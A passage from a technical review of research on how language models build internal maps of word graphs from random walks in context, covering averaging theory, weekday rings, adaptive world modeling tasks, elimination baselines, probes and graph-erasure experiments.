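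### Does averaging suppress the old meaning?

Yang and colleagues propose that a word's original meaning fades because much of it consists of high-frequency components, which are patterns that change sharply between neighbors on the new graph. Repeated averaging weakens these patterns, so the meaning they carry is "effectively erased" as the context and the number of layers grow.

The weekdays fit the first part of this account. On a ring that links days two apart, the calendar circle becomes a pattern with two waves, which is rougher than the one-wave pattern that forms the new ring. On a ring that links days three apart, it has three waves and is as rough as a pattern on seven nodes can be. But an old meaning can partly overlap with the smooth patterns that averaging favors. If words are placed at random on a 4 by 4 grid, an unrelated distinction such as food versus non-food has on average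 about 13% of its variance in the two smoothest patterns.

The second part is harder to reconcile with the experiment, because the calendar circle is still the largest pattern at layer 21. How serious this is for the theory depends on the residual connections. Without them, if neighbors on the new ring are two days apart in the week and attention is split equally between the same word and its neighbors, each layer would shrink the calendar circle relative to the new ring by a factor of 2.1. Five layers would shrink it about 40-fold and 21 layers about five million-fold, which is more than any plausible initial advantage could offset.

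With residual connections, a layer multiplies a pattern by $1+\rho_A+\rho_B\mu$, where $\rho_A$ and $\rho_B$ are the shares of attention that go to the same word and to its neighbors. If both shares are 0.2, the factors are 1.16 for the calendar circle and 1.32 for the new ring. The new ring then grows by only about 15% per layer relative to the calendar circle, so the calendar circle needs to start about 18 times as large to still be larger after 21 layers. If both shares are 0.05, it needs to start only 2.3 times as large. Weak attention to neighbors and a strong prior could explain the result within the averaging theory.

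The layers would not erase the calendar circle in either case, since they enlarge it in absolute terms. Yang and colleagues note that the disfavored patterns vanish completely if their eigenvalues are well below 1, but in this example residual connections raise the factors above 1. Their theorem predicts only which arrangement eventually dominates, and a finite model may never reach that point.

A model could also rebuild the old arrangement in ways the theory leaves out. In the theory, feed-forward networks can't add patterns of their own, but in a trained model they may recognize a weekday and write its calendar position into the residual stream again. Context can also strengthen a pretrained circle. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) shows that when a prompt makes clear that *May* is a month, the months' representations become increasingly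 circular from layer to layer. A text made up entirely of weekdays might have a similar effect. Although it contradicts their usual order, it confirms that the words are weekdays, which could activate the calendar circle more strongly than an ordinary sentence does.

If mixing moves Monday's vector only slightly, later layers might also largely correct the shift. Gupta and colleagues found that changes to a day's vector at layer 2 have the least effect on layer 28 when the vector is close to one of the seven days' usual positions. Applying this finding here is speculative, because they tested ordinary sentences and caution that low sensitivity may not reliably identify a model's natural states.

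Park and colleagues show the two weekday rings at a single layer. Measuring the variance in the calendar's plane and in the new ring's plane at every layer would distinguish steady averaging from rebuilding. With steady averaging, the new ring's variance should keep rising relative to the calendar's with depth, while with rebuilding, the calendar's relative variance should rise again at some layers.

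### Stating a new order instead of showing it

*Context Is King* reports the opposite when the prompt states the new order as a rule. In capable models from the Gemma and Qwen families, the activations' similarity to the imposed structure was 0.6 to 0.9, while their similarity to the pretrained one was close to zero. Replacing one item's activation with a second item's made the model answer with the second item's successor under the new rule. The new order therefore determined the model's answers as well as the main geometry of its activations.

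The old order can still be present when its similarity score is zero. Suppose that the imposed order is a ring linking days two apart, and that the calendar circle survives at right angles to it with half as much variance. If similarity is the correlation between squared distances, the score is 0.87 for the new order and exactly 0 for the calendar. The calendar's score is zero because days that are adjacent in one order are far apart in the other. Removing the new ring's plane and measuring similarity again would reveal the calendar circle.

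Even so, the geometry in *Context Is King* differs from that in the weekday experiment, where the calendar circle was the largest pattern. The two experiments used different models and different forms of evidence. A stated rule gives the whole order at once and tells the model to use it, whereas random pairs give only individual links, and the model has to infer that the usual order no longer applies. Giving Llama-3.1-8B the same shuffled week in both forms, and reading the activations at the same layer, would show how much the form matters.

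Other studies of graph tracing have mostly avoided such conflicts. Lepori and colleagues used semantically unrelated words. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* examined weekdays, months, letters and ages, but only in ordinary addition problems, and labeled its in-context graphs with arbitrary nouns. The evidence that a pretrained order can persist despite contradictory word pairs therefore comes mainly from the seven weekdays in one model. Months would be a good next case, because Llama 3 8B solves almost all of Engels and colleagues' month problems but only about 60% of the weekday ones. If a pretrained order persists because the model has learned it well, the order of the months should persist more strongly than that of the weekdays.

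## Can the model use the learned graph for another task?

A model can continue a walk by copying word pairs, so doing so is weak evidence that it can use the shape of the graph. A harder test is to have the model read the walk and then answer a different question about the same words. Lepori and colleagues designed such a question and concluded that language models mostly fail to use what they have learned. Matsutani and colleagues, who include Core Francisco Park from the original study, report that models do much better after reading solved examples whose graphs use other words or put the same words in different places.

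### Deployable and inert representations

Lepori and colleagues call a representation deployable in a context if it plays a causal role in the model's response to that context. Otherwise it is inert, even if researchers can decode it from the activations. A representation is flexibly deployable if the model can also use it in contexts other than the one that produced it. A representation of the grid that only helped the model continue the walk would be deployable but not flexibly deployable.

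These definitions are causal, but the main experiments measure accuracy. If a model fails at a task that needs the grid, it probably isn't using the grid well. But success doesn't prove that it is using the grid, because it may have found the answer some other way. Interventions such as those of Kowalyshyn and colleagues provide evidence that the representation plays a causal role during the walk, but copying can explain much of that evidence. A representation that has no effect in a new task may therefore have had none during the walk either.

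### A walk in the user's message

Chat models read conversations in which special tokens separate the user's messages from the model's replies. In one condition, Lepori and colleagues put the walk at the start of the model's own reply, so the model only had to continue it. In the other, they put the walk in the user's message with an instruction to give the next word, so several tokens came between the walk and the model's answer. Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank had already found that intervening tokens like these hurt predictions on ordinary sentences.

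The three Gemma 3 models and OLMo 2 13B, all trained to follow instructions, each read 1,000 placements of words on each of four graphs, at the context length where that model's geometry had been clearest. The models reliably gave a valid next word when the walk was in their reply, but struggled when it was in the user's message. Longer contexts didn't remove this gap in accuracy, which the paper shows in a chart without giving the numbers. The normalized energy and distance correlation were about equally good in both formats.

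Lepori and colleagues conclude that the representations are largely inert after the delay. Copying offers a simpler explanation. When the walk ends with *apple* and the model continues it directly, *apple* is the current token, and induction heads can look up what followed it before. When the walk is in the user's message, the current token is a marker that opens the model's reply. Earlier occurrences of that marker don't help, so the model must first retrieve *apple* and then look up what followed it. If starting the reply with *apple* restored accuracy, the missing step would be retrieval, and the geometry might have been irrelevant in both conditions.

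The model may also have too few layers left to use the graph. Attention in one layer can only use the output of earlier layers, so later tokens can't use the last layer's output. Lepori and colleagues measured the geometry in two of the last three layers, which is almost too late for other positions to use it. They suggest that training or interventions could help by making the new meanings available to earlier layers.

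### Two steps down

The new question is called adaptive world modeling. After the walk, the model reads a few word pairs that follow a rule and has to apply the rule to another word. On the 4 by 4 grid from the original experiment, "two steps down" could give these six pairs:

*apple* → *box*, *bird* → *sand*, *car* → *sun*, *house* → *rock*, *milk* → *math*, *opera* → *phone*

The model then gets *plane* and should answer *code*. The prompt never mentions rows or directions. *Plane* and *code* are not neighbors, so they never appear next to each other in the walk. Recalling which word most often comes two positions after *plane* doesn't work either. Two steps after *plane*, the walk is at *egg* with probability 1/6 and at *code* with probability 1/16, because two routes lead to *egg* and only one leads to *code*.

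A good map would make the problem easy. In the ideal drawing of the grid, the third row is exactly as far from the first as the fourth is from the second. All the pairs therefore have the same displacement, and a model could average it over the six examples and add it to the vector for *plane*:

$$\hat h=\bar h_{\text{plane}}+\frac{1}{6}\sum_{k=1}^{6}\left(\bar h_{\text{out},k}-\bar h_{\text{in},k}\right)$$

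Here $\bar h_{\text{in},k}$ and $\bar h_{\text{out},k}$ are the mean representations of the two words in pair $k$, and the answer is the word nearest to $\hat h$ in the plane of the drawing. Researchers could do this calculation on the measured activations. If it gave *code*, the activations would contain the information in a simple form that the model was failing to use.

Lepori and colleagues tested one-step and two-step rules on all four graphs. On the 5 by 5 grid, they also tested a rule that moves two steps one way and one step across. Most prompts had ten example pairs, but those for the two-step rule on the 4 by 4 grid had six because only eight pairs exist. The open models did poorly in every setting. Their better results included about 40% on the 4 by 4 grid for both the one-step and two-step rules. Gemma 3 27B did about as badly when the whole task was in the user's message, and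 longer contexts didn't help it either.

### What a model could score without a map

For one-step rules, the answer is always a neighbor of the given word. Lepori and colleagues calculate that a model that picked a neighbor at random would score 33% on the 4 by 4 grid, 31% on the 5 by 5 grid, 53% on the 16-word line, and 52% on the 25-word line. So 40% on the smaller grid is only slightly better than guessing among the neighbors.

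The same holds for the two-step rule, though the paper gives no baseline for it. The six pairs above use twelve different words, and *plane* is a thirteenth. A model that avoided all thirteen would have only *code*, *egg* and *mango* to choose from, and would be right a third of the time without reading the walk.

Elimination is even more powerful for one-step rules. Suppose the rule is "one step down" and the model knows each word's neighbors from the text. It can exclude any neighbor that is already the answer to another pair, and any neighbor that the rule maps to the word in question. If the ten example pairs are a random selection, guessing among the remaining neighbors gives these scores:

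| Graph | Random neighbor | Neighbor left after elimination |
|---|---|---|
| Line of 16 | 53% | 96% |
| 4 by 4 grid | 33% | 75% |

A model can therefore score high on a line without a map of the line. A missing map does not easily explain the low scores on the grid, since a model with only a list of neighbors could have scored about 75%. The open models apparently failed to combine the examples with the word pairs they had read, which is a more basic failure than not using the geometry.

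### When the prompt states the map

To check whether the models could work out the rule, Lepori and colleagues replaced the walk with a list of the words and their coordinates. Accuracy was usually much higher, and some models scored above 75% on the 4 by 4 grid with the one-step and two-step rules. So at least some of them could infer the rule from examples when given the coordinates.

This rules out one explanation of the failure, but it also changes the task. With written coordinates, a model can look up a word's two numbers, add 2 to one of them and find the word listed at the new coordinates, without representing the words in a grid.

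Lepori and colleagues then computed the normalized energy of the vectors for words inside the example pairs and compared it with that of the same words at the end of the walk. They used 50 new prompts for each model and graph. (The paper describes the ratio as the walk energy divided by the example energy, but its interpretation requires the reverse.) The energy was higher in the examples, which means that the vectors there reflected the graph less faithfully. The researchers take this as a sign that the models don't carry the learned representations over to the new task.

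Neighbor mixing predicts the same weakening in any task, because the mixing depends on each word following one of its neighbors. In a pair such as *apple* → *box*, the word before *box* is two steps away, and the word or label before *apple* needn't be a neighbor either, so the grid should fade as soon as the walk stops. A useful control would list the same words in random order after the walk, with no task, and measure the energy there. If the energy rose just as much, the weakening wouldn't be specific to adaptive world modeling.

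### Models that reason in text

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, so they could reconstruct the graph in words even if they could not use their internal representation of it. Lepori and colleagues tested GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The Gemini models could use up to 5,000 tokens of reasoning, and the GPT-5 models set their own reasoning length.

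Many of these models did much better than the open ones, and some achieved nontrivial accuracy on lines with one-step and two-step rules. Their accuracy was far lower on grids. This difference would make sense if they rebuilt the graph in text, because a line is easy to write down by chaining pairs together, while a grid requires fitting many links into two dimensions at once. Elimination also works better on lines.

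With the coordinates in the prompt, both Gemini models reached ceiling accuracy, so they could apply the rule. Lepori and colleagues also asked them to describe the structure behind 1,000 walks on grids. Another run of Gemini 2.5 Pro graded the descriptions and accepted any that mentioned a grid of the right size, even if the words were in the wrong places. Both models did well but not perfectly on this lenient test. When the prompt gave the grid's size and explained that the examples mapped one position to another, accuracy on the original task improved but still wasn't perfect.

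More reasoning didn't always help. Limiting Gemini 2.5 Pro to 128 reasoning tokens often lowered accuracy. Turning reasoning off in Gemini 2.5 Flash had mixed effects, but in many cases it greatly improved accuracy, especially when the model had to give the next word on a line. Lepori and colleagues speculate that Flash then had to rely on its internal representations instead of faulty written reasoning. This is hard to test because nobody outside Google can read Flash's activations. For the same reason, we can't conclude from closed models' failures that their representations are inert, since they may have no usable representation of the grid.

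All four models are from 2025. No published study appears to have tested a later model on this task with full reasoning. Matsutani and colleagues tested three newer closed models, but with reasoning switched off or set to low and answers limited to 16 tokens.

### Solved examples with new words

A September 2026 study by Matsutani and colleagues uses the two-step rule on five graphs: square grids of 4 by 4 and 5 by 5, a 3 by 5 grid, a 4 by 4 triangular grid and a 4 by 4 torus. The words are names of fruit, and the walks are short. A typical 64-word walk on the 4 by 4 grid crosses each link fewer than three times on average.

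Before the real question, the model reads up to 32 demonstrations. Each one is a solved problem with its own walk, example pairs, question and correct answer. The fruits are in different places every time, so the model can't reuse an answer and can only learn what kind of problem this is. With no demonstrations, the task is close to the one Lepori and colleagues tested, which open models failed.

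As the number of demonstrations increased from 0 to 32, accuracy rose and gradually leveled off on all five graphs for the Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. Llama-3.2-3B, Gemma 4 12B and Ministral 3 8B gave similar results. Demonstrations helped even when they came from the other four types of graph. The closed models were GPT-6.1-Terra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.7-Plus. GPT-6.1-Terra exceeded 80% accuracy with 32 demonstrations.

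Much of the improvement comes from elimination. Matsutani and colleagues split accuracy on the 4 by 4 square and triangular grids into two factors:

$$\text{accuracy}=P(\text{answer is one of the three unused words})\times P(\text{correct}\mid\text{one of the three})$$

A model that guesses among all sixteen words has a 3/16 chance of choosing one of the three words not seen in the examples, and a 1/3 chance that this word is the right one, so its accuracy is about 6%. If demonstrations only teach it to avoid the words it has already seen, accuracy rises to 33%. The chance of choosing an unseen word did increase with the number of demonstrations. The chance of then choosing the right one also rose above 1/3, modestly in Llama-3.2-3B and substantially in larger models, especially the closed ones. Matsutani and colleagues conclude that eliminating seen words explains much of the gain, but not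 all of it.

They also shuffled the words of the final walk, which removes its information about the graph. The open Qwen3 models, whose activations researchers can inspect, did nearly as well as before, so demonstrations had improved their results mostly for some reason other than helping them use the graph. The closed models did clearly worse. This is the best evidence that demonstrations help a model use the graph, but nobody outside the companies can inspect those models' activations.

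The walk's order could affect the model's score even if the model had no map. A two-step answer is never a neighbor of the question word, and a model that excluded both used words and neighbors would be right about 43% of the time on the 4 by 4 square grid. To prevent copying, the researchers also dropped any question whose answer appeared exactly two positions from the question word in the walk. A model that detected this pattern could exclude the words at that distance too, which would raise its score to at most about 54%.

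A score of 80% requires a better strategy, but that strategy could still be local, relying only on links between individual words. *Plane* is next to *milk*, the examples map *milk* to *math*, and *math* is next to *code*. A model that followed this chain would reach *code* without placing all sixteen words on a grid. It would have used the graph, but not necessarily the geometry shown in the plots.

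### What the demonstrations change inside the model

Matsutani and colleagues found that demonstrations did not make the graph easier for a probe to find, which suggests that they did not help the model build a better map. In Qwen3-4B on the 4 by 4 grid, the probe's AUROC at layer 20 was 0.78 without demonstrations and 0.76 with 16. The normalized energy also stayed about the same across settings.

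The directions that carried the information changed, however. A probe trained without demonstrations worked less well on activations from prompts that had them. At layer 36, its AUROC was 0.66 with 16 demonstrations, compared with 0.74 for a probe trained on that setting. Matsutani and colleagues also measured the overlap between the planes that two probes use, which is 1 for the same plane and 0 for planes at right angles:

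| Layer of Qwen3-4B | 0 and 16 demonstrations | 16 and 32 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.97 |
| 20 | 0.34 | 0.83 |
| 36 | 0.19 | 0.88 |

The planes thus stabilize as demonstrations accumulate, but in later layers the plane without demonstrations is quite different from the others. It still overlaps with them more than a random plane would, since two random planes in this model's 2,560 dimensions would have an overlap of about 0.001. Comparing two probes trained on separate sets of prompts without demonstrations would show how much of the difference comes from training noise.

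Demonstrations also shift the average of all the words' vectors, in a direction almost at right angles to the probe's plane. The probe uses only differences between words, so a shift common to all of them cancels out and can't explain why the old probe fails. The angle isn't surprising in itself, because a random direction in 2,560 dimensions would typically make an angle of about 88 degrees with any given plane. Matsutani and colleagues acknowledge that the angle alone is weak evidence and rely on the probes as well.

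As the model saw more example pairs, the normalized energy of its representations of the words in those pairs fell, and probes trained on the walk recovered the graph from them more accurately. These changes bear directly on Lepori and colleagues' measurements. At the position where the model gives its answer, attention also shifted from the example pairs toward the walk, mainly in the middle and later layers. This is what one would expect if the model had learned to look up the examples' words in the walk.

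### Erasing the graph

To test whether the model uses the information, Matsutani and colleagues removed it. At every layer, they subtracted the part of each word's vector in the final walk that made it differ from the average within the probe's plane. They then trained a new probe and repeated this, up to 20 times. As a control, they made changes of the same size in random directions perpendicular to the plane. They scored the effect by how much the log probability of the correct answer fell. A fall of 0.1 means the probability drops by about 10%.

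They compared the harm from erasing the graph with the harm from the random changes. The difference between the two grew from 0 to 16 demonstrations in all 15 combinations of model and graph, and the growth was statistically significant in 12. They conclude that demonstrations make the model rely more on its representation of the graph. Averaging their results over the five graphs gives a less clear picture:

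| Model | Graph erased, 0 demonstrations | Graph erased, 16 | Random change, 0 | Random change, 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.134 | 0.125 | 0.269 | 0.092 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.108 | 0.061 | 0.143 | 0.044 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.012 | 0.062 | 0.116 | 0.050 |

The largest model was the only one in which erasing the graph did more harm with demonstrations than without them. In the other two, the difference between erasing the graph and the control, which made random changes, grew entirely because the random changes became much less harmful. Without demonstrations, random changes did more damage than erasing the graph in 14 of the 15 combinations. Demonstrations may make the model more tolerant of disturbance in general but not of losing the graph, which would support the conclusion. Alternatively, the random changes may act as noise that mainly disrupts a model unsure of its task, in which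 case the comparison provides little evidence about the graph.

The erasure was also far from complete. At layer 20 of Qwen3-4B, a new probe still had an AUROC of about 0.70 without demonstrations and 0.68 with 16, so roughly 70% of its advantage over guessing remained. Removing the graph completely could therefore have a larger effect than the table shows.

Matsutani and colleagues report that demonstrations also improved accuracy on the ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, on choosing actions on web pages, and on finding legal moves in Othello. These results concern only accuracy, and the ARC scoring was lenient. It used the share of correct cells, so copying the input grid would score 51% on ARC-AGI-1 and 57% on ARC-AGI-2.

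### Why the two studies disagree

The two studies mostly agree about what happens without demonstrations. They disagree about whether a prompt can fix the problem, because Lepori and colleagues also put solved examples first and still found poor accuracy.

Their version gave the model three rounds, each with a 500-token walk on a 5 by 5 grid and three example pairs, and then a question. Every word kept its place in every round. Matsutani and colleagues object that this might let a model copy or eliminate answers across rounds, but that should have made the task easier. Keeping the words in place matters more because it changes what a model could learn from the prompt. Three rounds on the same grid add up to 1,500 tokens of walk and nine example pairs, which is almost the original task with its text in a different order. When the words change places in each demonstration, the model instead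 sees several separate examples of using a walk and a few pairs to reach a correct answer.

The studies also differ in ways that make the later task easier. Matsutani and colleagues scored the open models by the most probable word among the possible answers, so a model couldn't fail by replying with something else. They used up to 32 demonstrations instead of three rounds, and most of their results come from smaller graphs. Their open models were mainly base models, while Lepori and colleagues' models were instruction-trained. Running both kinds of prompt on Gemma 3 27B, with the same 5 by 5 grids and scoring, would show how much the new placements matter. Shuffling the final walk in both prompts would distinguish use of the graph from elimination.
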